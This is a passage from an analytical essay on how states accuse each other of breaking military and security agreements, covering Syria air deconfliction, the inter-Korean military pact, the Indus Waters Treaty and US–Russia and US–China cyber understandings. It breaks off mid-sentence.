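| Russia | June | 315 | Coalition flights, including drones, said to break the memorandum and protocols |
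| Russia | One day in mid-July | 12 | Drone flights "not coordinated with the Russian side" |
| Russia | January to June | 1,602 | Coalition violations of Syrian airspace around al-Tanf |
| Russia | 1 January to 29 July | 23 | Dangerous approaches to Russian aircraft |

The June figure averages between ten and eleven violations a day, and three daily counts that Gurinov gave in July were all twelve. Such steady numbers suggest he was counting routine drone patrols. The 1,602 violations at al-Tanf were of Syria's airspace, so that complaint is about the coalition being in the country at all. Only the 23 approaches resemble the close encounters that American commanders complained about most.

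Some of the Russian claims are hard to believe. Gurinov said on 30 July that an MQ-9 had dangerously approached a Su-34 fighter-bomber, but the MQ-9 is a slow propeller aircraft and is less likely than the Su-34 to have closed the distance. The same reasoning applies to the American EP-3 in the 2001 Hainan incident.

The American complaints also need some discounting, because two US headquarters with access to the memorandum's secret text described the same spring very differently. Lieutenant General Alexus Grynkewich, then the US air commander in the region, said he had never in his career seen such disregard for agreed rules. But the task force running the campaign against Islamic State reported that Russian violations between April and June were at the level of "historic norms" and that Russian forces mostly followed the protocols, according to the Lead Inspector General's *Operation Inherent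 Resolve*, a quarterly report to Congress.

### What outsiders could not check

US forces flew over western Syria only after alerting the Russians, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Gurinov was counting flights that the coalition had "not coordinated" with Russia. An American drone that crossed the area in July 2023 after its operators had telephoned the Russians would have complied with the protocols if they required only notice, but violated them if they required Russian consent. The wording of the protocols would probably settle the question, but outsiders don't have the text.

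Al-Tanf caused a similar dispute over what the protocols covered. According to the Lead Inspector General's *Operation Inherent Resolve* (2024), the task force admitted that the protocols covered the base only "loosely", unlike other zones, and said Russia took advantage of this to justify flying over the base. It also said Russia cited coalition flights in northern Syria, outside the area the protocols covered, to excuse its own conduct. But the task force listed "actual or perceived" coalition violations among the reasons for the Russian ones. The Russian complaints therefore weren't all invented, though outsiders couldn't tell how many were valid.

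The rules for Syria were secret, but the US and Russia accused each other publicly of breaking them. Each government could therefore impress its own audience without having to show that the rule it cited existed. The US–Soviet naval agreement had a public text, and the two navies met privately each year to discuss who had broken it.

### Flares, footage and what followed

Russian harassment of American drones worsened in July 2023. On 5 July Russian jets dropped parachute flares in front of drones that were hunting Islamic State, and one pilot switched on his afterburner ahead of an MQ-9, which made the drone harder to control. More flares followed the next day. On 7 July Russian aircraft made 18 close passes at three MQ-9s in almost two hours, according to the US statement in The Atlas News' *U.S. Air Force MQ-9s Harrassed by Russian Fighters for Third Consecutive Day* (2023). On 16 July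 a Russian fighter forced an American surveillance plane with four people aboard to fly through its wake. A week later a flare damaged an MQ-9's propeller. AFP's *US says Russia damaged American drone over Syria* (2023) reproduced the picture of it that the Pentagon released.

The footage was much better evidence than a tally, because a viewer could see a Russian jet and a flare without knowing what the protocols required. Gurinov said on 29 July that coalition aircraft had aimed weapons-guidance systems at Russian planes in 11 encounters that year, and that the planes' defences had released flares automatically. The US Air Force had already denied cueing weapons at Russian aircraft, in a June statement quoted in Al Arabiya's *In Syria, Russia has stopped adhering to safe air protocols* (2023). The footage could not settle this dispute, because a drone's camera doesn't record what a Russian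 pilot's warning system detected. But an automatic flare release does not explain the afterburner on 5 July or the 18 passes in one encounter.

Publishing the complaints did not quickly reduce the violations. The Americans counted 63 in the 50 days up to 19 April, or about 1.3 a day, and another 22 in the nine days after they published their complaints, or about 2.4 a day. But the total of armed overflights stayed at 26, so the Russians may have stopped the most threatening kind of flight for a while. In July the harassment continued for weeks after the first videos came out.

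According to the Lead Inspector General, the task force reported that Russian violations fell "significantly and progressively" in number and severity after July, through August and September. The footage may have contributed by making the flights embarrassing, but there are other possible explanations. A damaged drone and a near miss with a crewed plane may have alarmed Russian commanders. The United States had sent F-22 fighters to the region in June, although they evidently did not deter the flights in July. Russia had also been moving equipment out of Syria for its war in Ukraine. No count was published for those months, so the size of the fall is unknown. By the last quarter of 2023, Russian aircraft were again flying "routinely" near coalition forces.

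American intelligence thought Russia wanted the United States out of Syria. If so, Russian commanders had a reason to keep the flights risky. Weiss and Ng found that in earlier years Russian officers had sometimes created dangerous situations to force a conversation on the hotline or get a deconfliction agreement changed in their favour. An American complaint may only have confirmed to them that the tactic was working, as with China's intercepts.

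### After Assad

Assad's government, which Russia had intervened to protect, fell in December 2024, and Russia pulled its remaining forces back to its two main bases, at Khmeimim and the port of Tartus. The deconfliction telephone line remained in place, and the Lead Inspector General reported that Russia stayed in the arrangement and went on violating its protocols.

Neither side appears to have announced an end to the memorandum, but it has less and less to regulate. By late 2025 the US regional commander was dealing directly with Syria's new president, according to the Lead Inspector General's *Operation Inherent Resolve* (2026). Rudaw, citing a later inspector general's report, reported that Syrian government forces advanced in January 2026 into the north-east, where most of the SDF's territory had been, and that this sped up the withdrawal of American troops.

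## Suspending an agreement in reply to a violation: Korea, and India and Pakistan

Russia twice announced it was suspending the Syria memorandum, but the telephone line kept working both times. Governments on the Korean peninsula and in South Asia have gone further, accusing the other side of wrongdoing and then no longer keeping some of their own promises.

### What the two Koreas promised

On 19 September 2018, during a summit in Pyongyang, North and South Korea signed the Comprehensive Military Agreement. Its purpose was to prevent accidental clashes along the Military Demarcation Line, which has divided the two countries since the armistice of 1953. The line runs through the Demilitarized Zone (DMZ), a buffer strip that both armies guard. The main promises were these:

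- From 1 November 2018, neither side would hold live-fire artillery drills, or field exercises by a regiment or anything larger, within 5 kilometres of the line. Both would also stop live fire and naval manoeuvres in a zone off each coast, according to the copy of the text at Columbia Law School.
- Aeroplanes would stay at least 40 kilometres from the line in the east and 20 in the west, and helicopters at least 10. Drones and balloons had their own limits.
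- Both sides would withdraw from some of their guard posts inside the DMZ. The North blew up 10 of the 11 posts on its list, as Bloomberg's *North Korea Brings Backs Weapons and Troops to Shut Border Posts* recalls.
- Soldiers in the Joint Security Area, where the two sides meet face to face, would go unarmed.

These limits are much easier to check than the Syria memorandum's "safe distance", but they did not restrict the two armies equally. Critics in Seoul complained for years that the no-fly zones made it harder for the South to watch the North's forces.

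### One clause, then everything

South Korea's defence ministry counted 17 North Korean violations up to the end of 2022, 15 of them in that year, including five drones that flew into the South in December. President Yoon Suk Yeol, a conservative who had taken office that year, soon raised the idea of suspending the agreement. Shin Won-sik, who became defence minister in October 2023, disliked the agreement's no-fly zones and threatened to withdraw if the North launched a satellite, according to *North Korea Ends Inter-Korean Military Agreement* (Davenport, 2024).

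North Korea launched a military reconnaissance satellite late on 21 November 2023, after two failed attempts that year. The next day, South Korea's cabinet suspended one provision of the 2018 inter-Korean military agreement, Article 1, Clause 3, which contains the no-fly zones. The Korea Times' *S. Korea partially suspends 2018 inter-Korean military accord* (2023) reported that the suspension took effect at 3 p.m. that day and that surveillance flights near the border would resume. Prime Minister Han Duck-soo said the launch showed that the North had no will to abide by the agreement.

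The launch violated UN Security Council resolutions that bar the North from using ballistic missile technology, as The Diplomat's *What Was in the Now Scrapped Inter-Korea Military Agreement* (2023) pointed out, but it did not break the agreement. The South therefore had to base its case under the agreement on the earlier violations, and the ministry's count of those stopped almost eleven months before the launch.

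On 23 November North Korea's defence ministry declared it would "never be bound" by the agreement again. It promised to restore every military measure it had halted and to send stronger forces and new weapons to the border, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea vows to restore all military measures* (2023). South Korean officials called their own step a minimum measure of self-defence and insisted the agreement still existed.

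The North began to act the next day. It put soldiers back at all 11 guard posts and brought in heavy weapons, according to a defence ministry statement reported in Yang's *North GP Seen with Thermal Imaging Equipment*. It also opened many more of the gun ports for its coastal artillery and gave its soldiers in the Joint Security Area their pistols back. The first new guard posts were wooden, but by January the North was rebuilding them in concrete, The Korea Times reported (2024).

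The guard posts are good evidence that the agreement restrained the North in some ways, even if the North broke other parts of it when it wanted to. The North left the posts unoccupied for about five years, through all 17 of the violations that Seoul counted, and sent soldiers back within two days of the South's suspension. This counts against critics who had said that the agreement existed in name only because the South alone was keeping it.

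*DPRK Military Commentator's Article* (2023), published by the North Korean state news agency KCNA, cited the same text against the South. The commentator argued that nothing in the agreement forbids satellites, and noted that South Korea had just launched a reconnaissance satellite too. The article's tally for January to October 2023 includes more than 3,200 loudspeaker broadcasts and some 1,270 intrusions by warships. As with the Russian counts in Syria, most of this tally can't be matched to a rule. The commentator cites a clause for only two accusations, both about South Korean artillery fire near the line, in October 2022 and March 2023. That fire would have violated the firing limits if it fell within 5 kilometres.

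The commentator was most interested in who had ended the agreement. The Diplomat reported that some experts had already suspected the North of using violations to make the agreement meaningless, without renouncing it, so that Seoul would end it and take the blame. If that was the plan, the South's partial suspension helped, because Pyongyang could present its own much larger step as a reply to Seoul's suspension of one clause.

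### Balloons, and full suspension

In late May and early June 2024, North Korea sent hundreds of balloons carrying rubbish and manure over the border, in anger at South Korean activists who had been sending leaflets north. On 2 June the South threatened "unbearable" retaliation, and the North abruptly said it would stop. The South's national security council still decided the next day to suspend the agreement fully, according to Michigan Public's *South Korea says it will suspend peace deal with North Korea* (2024). Yoon approved the suspension on 4 June. The government also blamed the North for jamming satellite navigation signals, and said the suspension would last until the two sides had restored mutual trust.

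The timing made little sense as a way of changing the North's behaviour. The North had just promised to stop in response to the threat, and the South carried out a penalty anyway, so Pyongyang gained nothing by giving way. The South had also weakened its own complaint in November by suspending the clause that limited balloon flights near the line. But Han told the cabinet that the North's withdrawal had already made the pact "nominal" and that the pact was hurting the South's military readiness, as Daum's *South Korea suspends pact, resumes border military activities* reports. On that view, the South was dropping restrictions that it alone still observed, and punishing the North was secondary.

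### Attempts at repair, 2025 to 2026

Lee Jae Myung, who became president in June 2025, wanted to lower tensions. His government switched off South Korea's propaganda loudspeakers along the border and took down the fixed ones, and the North then stopped its own broadcasts. The Standard's *N Korea's Kim Yo Jong warns S Korea* describes the exchange. The two sides achieved this modest success without reviving an agreement, and each could hear whether the other had stopped broadcasting.

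The agreement itself proved much harder to revive. In November 2025 Seoul offered military talks on where the demarcation line runs, but Pyongyang did not answer. On 18 September 2026, OhmyNews (2026), a South Korean news site, described the agreement as void in practice and said that Lee's government was considering a partial restoration that would include the no-fly zones. Moon Jae-in, who signed the 2018 summit declaration as president, called restoring the agreement the most urgent task and wanted to add provisions on drones and cyberattacks. The South could restore its own restrictions unilaterally, but it would then be flying less with no guarantee of anything in return.

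Three days later a mine exploded in the DMZ and injured three South Korean service members. Yi (2026), in *President keeps NK dialogue push amid DMZ mine dispute*, reported that Seoul had concluded North Korean troops laid it, and that the US-led United Nations Command, which oversees the armistice on the southern side, had called the blast an armistice violation. The North called the accusation a fabrication. In October Kim Yo-jong, the North Korean leader's sister, complained of 2,780 warning broadcasts and 201 warning shots by South Korean troops. South Korea's defence ministry answered that the 1953 armistice permitted them, according to Bahk (2026), in *Seoul dismisses Pyongyang's criticism of border warning shots as 'groundless'*.

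In 2023 the two Koreas at least argued over the same text. By October 2026 Seoul was citing the armistice, while an adviser to the North's defence ministry said only that its army knew where its border was "better than any others". The South fires warning shots when it thinks northern soldiers have crossed the military demarcation line (MDL). But many of the 1,292 markers that once showed the line have disappeared, so the two armies and the UN Command all place parts of it differently, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul proposes talks with Pyongyang over disputed MDL, but response unlikely*. Indian and Chinese patrols have the same problem in Ladakh.

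On 23 October, Seoul offered talks again and added restoring military communication lines to the agenda. The two militaries had last held formal talks in October 2018. Kim Yo-jong had announced that North Korean loudspeakers would be ready along the whole border by the end of the month, and Seoul had promised a "proportionate measure" if they came on. Kim Taehun (2026) reported in *Kim Yo-jong Warned of Resuming Loudspeakers in October* that the South's military had still not confirmed any broadcasts on 1 November. Officials in Seoul were still frustrated in mid-November. According to Bosack (2026), in *Why Seoul still hasn’t succeeded in turning the DMZ*, they admitted in that autumn's parliamentary audits that their effort to make the DMZ a "peace zone", another aim of the 2018 agreement, had not progressed as they hoped.

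### India stops applying a water treaty

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. The next day India announced that it was holding the Indus Waters Treaty "in abeyance" until Pakistan "credibly and irrevocably" ended its support for cross-border terrorism.

The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960, which the World Bank helped to broker, gives India the three eastern rivers of the Indus basin. It gives Pakistan most of the use of the three western rivers, which flow through Indian-held territory first. Pakistan gets about 80 per cent of the water, and most of its farming depends on it. India accepted limits on the dams and reservoirs it could build on the western rivers.

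The wrong India alleged, the killing of tourists, had little to do with water and was not a material breach of a river treaty. Mohammad Usman Bhatti, a researcher in New Delhi, presents India's case as one of reciprocity, in which a state that destroys trust can't expect the benefits of cooperation. The Tribune's *India's national interests at heart of Indus Treaty debate* summarises his argument and also records older Indian grievances about the treaty, including delays to hydropower projects that Pakistan had challenged. Even before the attack, then, India had reasons to want a different treaty, just as Shin wanted an end to the no-fly zones before the satellite launch.

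Pakistan replied on 24 April that it could hold all its bilateral agreements with India in abeyance, including the Simla Agreement of 1972. In that agreement, the two countries promised to settle their disputes peacefully between themselves and to respect the Line of Control in Kashmir. Pakistan claimed a right to suspend the agreements but didn't say it was using that right. The claim was in tension with Pakistan's main argument that a state can't suspend a treaty on its own. Pakistan could still reconcile the two by calling its threat a countermeasure against India's earlier breach.

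Neither government has changed its position much since. India rejected an award by a Court of Arbitration under the treaty as "null and void", saying the court was illegally constituted, according to *Indus Water Treaty Suspended Over Pakistan Terrorism* (2026). Pakistani officials have reported unusual changes in river flows, and in October Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif said Pakistan would treat any violation of the treaty as an "act of war" (Arab News' *Pakistan says water is ‘red line’* (2026)).

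### The agreements they left alone

Indian strikes on Pakistan on 7 May 2025 began four days of fighting. On 10 May Pakistan's director-general of military operations called his Indian counterpart on the hotline between their offices, and the two agreed to stop all firing that afternoon. The governments disagree about how much American diplomacy contributed to the ceasefire, but they needed the officers' call to put it into effect. The hotline had stayed open through a fortnight in which both governments were abandoning agreements or threatening to.

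India and Pakistan also have an agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations. They signed it in 1988, and since 1992 they have exchanged lists of the sites every 1 January. On 1 January 2026 each foreign ministry gave its list to the other country's diplomats, at the same time in both capitals (Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Annual exchange of lists of nuclear installations and facilities*, 2026). It was the 35th exchange in a row (News On AIR, *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement*, 2026). They exchanged lists of prisoners the same day, and India asked for the release of 167 fishermen and civilians who had finished their sentences (Rediff, *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations*, 2026).

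Pakistan's claim in April 2025 covered every bilateral agreement, so it could have withheld the nuclear list, and India could have done the same. Neither did, probably because each would have put its own reactors at risk as much as the other's. The water treaty, by contrast, mostly restricts India, which is upstream, and mostly protects Pakistan, so India could suspend it with little immediate harm to itself. Suspending the water treaty would not have helped Pakistan, so it threatened to suspend the Simla Agreement, which India has long cited to keep outsiders out of the Kashmir dispute.

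The Korean case fits this explanation fairly well. Seoul first suspended the clause it found most burdensome. The North's commentator wrote that the agreement "weighs against the military operations" of the North's army, so Pyongyang may have been glad to be rid of it. China's suspension of military talks in 2022 was similar, since the United States wanted those talks more than China did.

Lopsidedness doesn't fully explain which agreements are suspended. A hotline protects both sides, yet the military hotlines between the two Koreas are down, and Seoul keeps asking to restore them. North Korea has been building fences and laying mines, and it may prefer that the South not know what its soldiers will do next. India and Pakistan, by contrast, were exchanging fire in May 2025, and both wanted a way to stop. Publicity also matters, because a government under pressure after a massacre wants to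 be seen doing something large, and few voters would have noticed if it had withheld a list of reactors.

The lists are limited evidence of restraint, however. Each country gives up almost nothing by handing one over, and the exchange doesn't prove that either air force would spare the sites in a longer war.

### How much to suspend

Apart from the legal requirement of proportion, suspending only part of an agreement has a practical advantage, because the state still has the rest to bargain with.

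The game in the first section makes the trade-off clearer. Cheating there gained a state 2 at once and cost it 2 in every later round without the agreement. Suppose the injured state responds by permanently suspending a share *s* of the agreement, where *s* = 1 means all of it. The cheating state then loses 2*s* in every later round. If it values each round at *w* times the one before, the total loss is worth 2*sw*/(1 − *w*). The threat works if this loss is at least 2, so *w* must be at least 1/(1 + *s*). This minimum is 0.5 for total suspension, as in the first section, and about 0.67 for suspending half the agreement, so the threat of partial suspension restrains only a more patient partner.

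Now suppose the injured state has suspended half the agreement, and the partner could gain another 2 by breaking the rest. Only half the agreement's value remains to be lost, so a threat to suspend the rest also needs a *w* of at least 0.67. A partner whose *w* is 0.6 would have complied at the outset, because total suspension would have meant losing 3 to gain 2. Once half the agreement is suspended, it can lose only 1.5, so it cheats. After total suspension it has nothing left to lose, and no value of *w* is enough to deter it.

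Whether a suspension counts as proportionate depends on what the other side loses by it, which the number of suspended clauses doesn't measure. South Korea suspended one clause out of many, but it was probably the one North Korea valued most, since it had kept South Korean surveillance aircraft away from the border. India suspended one treaty out of many, but it was the one that protects Pakistan's farms. Even a modest suspension may also give a partner that already wants to leave an excuse to do so, as South Korea's may have done in 2023.

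### When the threat has been used

A threat to suspend an agreement arguably restrains the other side only until the threat is carried out. While the agreement is in force, each side has something to lose by breaking it. Once the injured side suspends it, the other side suffers that loss whatever it does next, so the agreement no longer gives it a reason to hold back. North Korea's commentator made nearly the same argument in December 2023, saying that because the South had broken faith, the North's army could now act "at will", "not hampered or bound by any agreement".

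Events in Korea mostly support the argument. The North put troops back in the guard posts after the suspension, and by June 2024 Seoul had little left to withdraw. But the threat had not worked very well before the suspension either, since Shin's warning did not stop the satellite launch. A state will accept losing an agreement to get something it wants more, and North Korea badly wanted the satellite.

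A suspension can still influence the other side if the suspending state is willing to lift it, because having something to gain by changing its conduct can work about as well as having something to lose. But the other side has to know what change would be enough. South Korea's condition, "until mutual trust is restored", has no obvious test, and neither does India's demand for a "credible" and "irrevocable" end to Pakistan's support for terrorism. India's condition is especially hard for Pakistan to meet because Pakistan denies giving that support, so any visible change would look like a confession. The loudspeaker dispute of 2025 was easier to resolve because turning the loudspeakers off was enough.

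India's suspension has an advantage over South Korea's because most of its harm is still to come. India can't divert a large river until it has built the tunnels and reservoirs, so Pakistan has reason to want the treaty restored before then. In November 2026 Musadik Malik, the Pakistani climate minister who had once threatened to "cut off that hand" that took Pakistan's water, came to New Delhi for a regional forum. Malik said Pakistan would discuss the treaty if India invited it to, according to Daily Thanthi, an Indian newspaper. India's foreign ministry had already said on the day the forum opened that there was "absolutely no change" in its position (Republic World's *‘Absolutely No Change’*).

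## US cyber agreements with Russia and China: promises whose breach is hidden

In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed on a way to ask each other about cyber incidents, and in 2015 the United States and China agreed that neither government would steal business secrets by hacking. South Korea could see northern soldiers return to their guard posts, and Pakistan can measure the water that reaches it, but a government may not learn for months that its networks have been hacked, and may never be able to prove publicly who sent the hackers.

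### A nuclear channel for questions about hacking

The arrangement with Russia used offices that already existed. Since 1988 the US State Department and the Russian defence ministry have each run a nuclear risk reduction centre. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) describes a crisis channel that staff keep open day and night and test every two hours. Most messages are routine, such as the notices that arms control treaties require, but the centres can also send unscheduled ones. On 11 September 2001, when the Pentagon's link to the Russian military was down, the State Department used its centre to tell Moscow that American forces had gone on higher alert and that this was "not directed at Russia".

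At a summit in Northern Ireland on 17 June 2013, Presidents Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin extended the system to cyber incidents. The White House's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation on Information and Communications Technology Security* lists three measures. The two countries' computer emergency teams would swap technical data on malicious software that seemed to come from the other's territory. Either government could send a formal inquiry about a serious incident through the nuclear centres. A secure telephone line would link the White House's cybersecurity coordinator and the deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council in a crisis.

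These measures provide for talks but don't forbid any kind of hacking, much like the 1998 maritime agreement between the United States and China.

The channel has carried few cyber messages. The American centre's director told Gottemoeller and Zhukov that there were 26 cyber notifications from 2017 to 2022, including those under a separate scheme of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). In 2022 alone, the centre handled more than 2,000 notifications under New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' nuclear arsenals.

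### The warning of 31 October 2016

In 2016 Russian military intelligence broke into the networks of the Democratic National Committee. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* found that most of the senior officials it interviewed first learned of the break-in from the press. They took it for ordinary espionage, which the US and Russia both practise and expect. Stolen documents began to appear online in June, but the Obama administration became fully engaged only after the CIA's director, John Brennan, briefed a small group on new intelligence.

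By the end of October, Washington had warned Moscow several times. Brennan raised the interference with the head of Russia's security service, who denied it. Obama confronted Putin in China in early September and deliberately left the consequences vague. On 7 October the administration publicly blamed the Russian government for the stolen emails. The same day Susan Rice, the national security adviser, gave the Russian ambassador a letter for Putin that warned of severe economic consequences. About a week later the ambassador brought back a denial and a reminder that Russia was a nuclear power.

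The United States sent the message of 31 October through the nuclear centres, eight days before the election. The public version of the Senate report blacks out the warning, but officials leaked parts of it to NBC News. Electrospaces' *Obama used a cybersecurity link for the first time to warn Russia* (2016) reports that the message said international law, "including the law for armed conflict", applied in cyberspace and that the United States would hold Russia to it. It invoked general international law, since the 2013 arrangement contained no rule to cite. One intelligence official called the message "muddled" because it drew no clear line and gave no clear warning about the consequences.

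The first message also complained about scanning of state election systems. On 7 October the administration had said publicly that most of this scanning came from servers operated by a Russian company, but that it could not yet attribute the activity to the Russian government. An inquiry channel suits such a case because a government can ask about an act before it is ready to accuse anyone. Rice told the Senate committee that she did not see using the channel as escalatory. Russian officials had often objected that the Americans weren't using official channels, and the message removed that objection.

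### What Russia answered

The Senate committee knew of eight messages in the exchange, four from each side, but only three had any substance. The Americans sent their complaint and then further technical information. Russia denied any connection with the activity and said it had suffered some of the same attacks.

Moscow later cited the correspondence in its own defence. Nikolai Murashov, a Russian cybersecurity official, said in December 2018 that his agency had sent an "exhaustive answer" before Donald Trump's inauguration, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Ready to Publish Correspondence on Alleged U.S. Election Interference* (2018). He offered to publish the messages if Washington agreed. Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov repeated the offer a year later at a press conference in Washington, according to the State Department transcript, *Secretary Michael R. Pompeo and Russian Foreign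 Minister Sergey Lavrov* (Pompeo, 2019). He said Russia had asked the Americans to present their facts and had received "zero response". Secretary of State Mike Pompeo replied that Washington would publish what it thought appropriate and had already shared plenty of facts with the Russians, Good Morning America reported.

Lavrov's account is hard to reconcile with the technical information the Senate committee found in the exchange. It also fits poorly with Murashov's statement, reported in Fox Business' *Russian official offers to unveil correspondence with US*, that his agency answered the first American query and "subsequent requests". But the documents are secret, so outsiders can't judge whether the technical information was any good, and each government could describe the documents in whatever way suited it, as with the Syria memorandum.

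### Did the warnings work?

Obama thought his warning to Putin had worked. In December 2016 he said that he had told Putin in September to "cut it out" and that "we did not see further tampering of the election process", according to DW's *Obama warned Putin over US elections* (2016). Rice also told the Senate committee that she had seen no sign of new hacking before the election.

They were wrong about what Russia was doing. The Senate committee found that Russian military intelligence was still probing county election websites in Georgia, Iowa and Florida in October. Days before the vote, Russian military intelligence sent more than 100 emails carrying malicious software to election officials and organisations in Florida. The release of stolen emails and the covert social media campaign also continued.

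Obama's inference was weak even without the later evidence, because American agencies could easily have missed continued hacking. Suppose an official thought Russia equally likely to stop or continue, and expected the agencies to notice continued hacking half the time. If the agencies saw nothing, the official should still put the chance that Russia had continued at one in three. The same inference is much safer at sea, because a captain knows whether a destroyer is still cutting across the bow.

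Avril Haines, the deputy national security adviser, claimed more narrowly that Obama's warning in September had deterred Russia from manipulating the vote itself. This is possible, but the administration had said on 7 October that altering ballot counts would be extremely difficult even for a nation-state, so Russia may have lacked the means. The committee concluded only that the high-level warnings "may or may not have tempered" Russian activity. The effect of the October message is even less clear, because it followed Obama's in-person warning and a written threat to the Russian economy.

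### The promise of September 2015

The understanding with China did include a rule, and Washington had spent more than a year building pressure for it. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese army officers with hacking American companies, and Beijing suspended a joint working group on cyber issues in response. In April 2015 Obama signed an order allowing the government to freeze the property of people behind major cyberattacks. By late August, weeks before President Xi Jinping's state visit, newspapers reported that the administration was preparing sanctions against Chinese companies. On 16 September Obama called the theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*.

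Obama announced the agreement on 25 September 2015, while Xi was in Washington. According to the official record of the Obama administration (2015), the United States and China agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets and other confidential business information, for commercial advantage. They did not sign a treaty, and Obama called the promise a "common understanding".

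They also set up a way to follow up complaints. Each side promised timely answers to the other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity, and updates on the resulting investigations, according to the White House text in Akin Gump's *China-U.S. Agreement on Cyber-Theft for Commercial Gain*. Senior officials would meet twice a year to review how good and prompt the answers were. These meetings resembled the annual naval reviews but would cover criminal investigations instead of ship handling.

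*Obama announces 'understanding' with China's Xi on cyber theft but remains wary* (Spetalnick and Martina, 2015) reported that Obama still threatened sanctions against Chinese hackers who persisted. He needed a penalty from outside the agreement because the United States had little to withhold within it. Obama said that his government already did not hack for commercial gain. If that was true, China would have lost nothing had the United States suspended its promise not to do so, whereas the Soviet Navy stood to lose American restraint at sea if the 1972 agreement collapsed.

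### A fall that began too early

In June 2016 FireEye, an American security company, published *Red Line Drawn*, a study of hacking by 72 groups that it believed were based in China or working for the Chinese state. FireEye had found these groups inside organisations' networks 262 times since early 2013, 182 times in the United States and the rest in 25 other countries. It linked these compromises to groups by the tools and methods used. The monthly number of active compromises fell from about 60 in early 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016.

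The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi reached their agreement, so the agreement can't have started it. FireEye treated the agreement as one point in a longer change and cited several other causes, including Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, the public exposure of Chinese hacking and the American charges of 2014. The threat of sanctions may have added to the decline in 2015, and the agreement may then have helped to keep the numbers low.

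The data also have gaps. FireEye could count only the intrusions it found, mostly on its clients' networks, so hackers who became more careful would seem to have stopped. Its count didn't separate commercial theft from spying that the promise allowed. Some of the hacking may also have moved from the army to China's civilian intelligence service, since the United States charged army officers in 2014 but accused hackers linked to that service in 2018. The fall in intrusions was probably real, given its size, but it is weak evidence that citing the promise restrained anyone.

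### The accusations of 2018

In March 2018 the US Trade Representative published the findings of an investigation into Chinese trade and technology practices. The report cited the 2015 promise and concluded that China had continued to break into American companies' networks. The findings also covered matters such as forced technology transfer, and the Trump administration used them to justify tariffs on Chinese goods.

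On 20 December 2018 the Justice Department unsealed an indictment of two Chinese men, Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong. Prosecutors said the men worked for a company in Tianjin and acted in association with the local bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. Their group had allegedly broken into firms that run computer networks for other businesses and used this access to reach the clients. When he announced the charges, Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein said the hacking violated China's 2015 commitment. Britain and several other allies criticised China the same day.

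China's foreign ministry replied that the United States had fabricated the accusations and that China had never taken part in or supported the theft of commercial secrets. It accused the United States of itself spying on foreign governments and companies. Beijing did not say that the promise had lapsed or that China was entitled to break it. After the shots of September 2020, India and China also each denied having fired. But denial carried less risk for Beijing in 2018, because nobody outside the two governments and the affected companies had witnessed anything.

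### Why it is hard to make the accusation stick

The White House's written version of the 2015 promise covers theft only when the aim is to give companies or commercial sectors a competitive advantage. Suppose Chinese hackers copy the plans of a jet engine from an American manufacturer. Giving the plans to a Chinese engine maker would break the promise, but giving them to the air force would be ordinary espionage, which the promise doesn't cover. The records on the victim's computers look the same in both cases, so the accuser has to find out who received the plans in China. Even that is inconclusive if the recipient is a state-owned company that builds both military and civilian engines. The DNC break-in was similarly ambiguous until the stolen documents appeared online.

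Attribution also takes time. The Obama administration blamed Russia for the DNC hack almost four months after the break-in became public. Prosecutors charged 12 Russian military intelligence officers in July 2018, more than twenty months after the message sent through the nuclear centres.

In the game in the first section, slower attribution makes compliance harder to sustain. The injured state there responded in the round after the breach. If it instead needs *k* rounds to establish who was responsible, the cheat gains 2 in each of those rounds and loses 2 in every later round. Complying is then at least as good as cheating only if *w*ᵏ is at least 0.5. The minimum *w* is 0.5 when *k* is 1, as in the original game, and rises to about 0.84 when *k* is 4 and 0.94 when *k* is 12.

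A government that knows who carried out a cyberattack may still not want to prove it, because revealing an intercepted message or a source inside the other side's intelligence service could mean losing that source. In 2016 CIA Director John Brennan shared his intelligence on Russia only in person, with a restricted group. The Senate Intelligence Committee thought this secrecy understandable but found that it had limited the government's ability to respond. The Pentagon and the National Security Agency also worried that retaliating in cyberspace would reveal American methods to the Russians.

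Using contractors also makes a breach easier to deny. The 2015 promise forbids a government to "knowingly support" theft, so even proof that a private company's employees did the hacking does not show who gave the orders. Russian officers used the same defence at Khasham when they disowned the Wagner fighters.

Private security firms supplied some of the evidence that governments wouldn't. In February 2013 Mandiant, an American firm, traced years of intrusions at 141 organisations to a Chinese army unit in Shanghai. The five officers the US charged the next year belonged to that unit. CrowdStrike, which the DNC hired to clean up its network, publicly blamed Russian intelligence for the breach in June 2016, well before the US government did. These firms can publish what they find on a client's computers without endangering a spy. But they sell protection against hackers, so they gain from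 the publicity, and they rarely see what happens to stolen files.

Indictments go further because they name people, dates and methods. Much of what the Senate committee reported about Russian activity in Florida and other states came from the July 2018 indictment. Prosecutors can also build a case around evidence that reveals little about secret sources. But neither Russia nor China hands over its own intelligence officers, so courts seldom test the evidence. The government's technical reports have been less persuasive. According to Electrospaces, outside experts found its December 2016 report on Russian hacking inconsistent and hardly useful.

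### Could the naval agreement work in cyberspace?

In September 2020 Russia suggested that it and the United States start again with agreed rules. *Statement by H.E. Mr. Vladimir Putin, President of the Russian Federation* (Putin, 2020) proposed an agreement on preventing incidents "in the information space", modelled on the 1972 naval agreement, and an exchange of guarantees that neither country would interfere in the other's elections. Western commentators mostly dismissed the offer, which came from a government that denied having interfered in the 2016 US election.

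The idea itself was not only Russian, since American officials had raised it before. Bahney, Reiber and colleagues (2021), in *The Pro and Contra of an Incidents at Sea Agreement for Cyberspace*, set out the case on both sides. Benjamin Bahney, Jonathan Reiber and Brandon Williams, who work on security policy in the United States, argue against copying the agreement. Alexander Klimburg, who directs a research programme on cyber policy in The Hague, argues for trying. Klimburg goes through the naval text and looks for equivalents:

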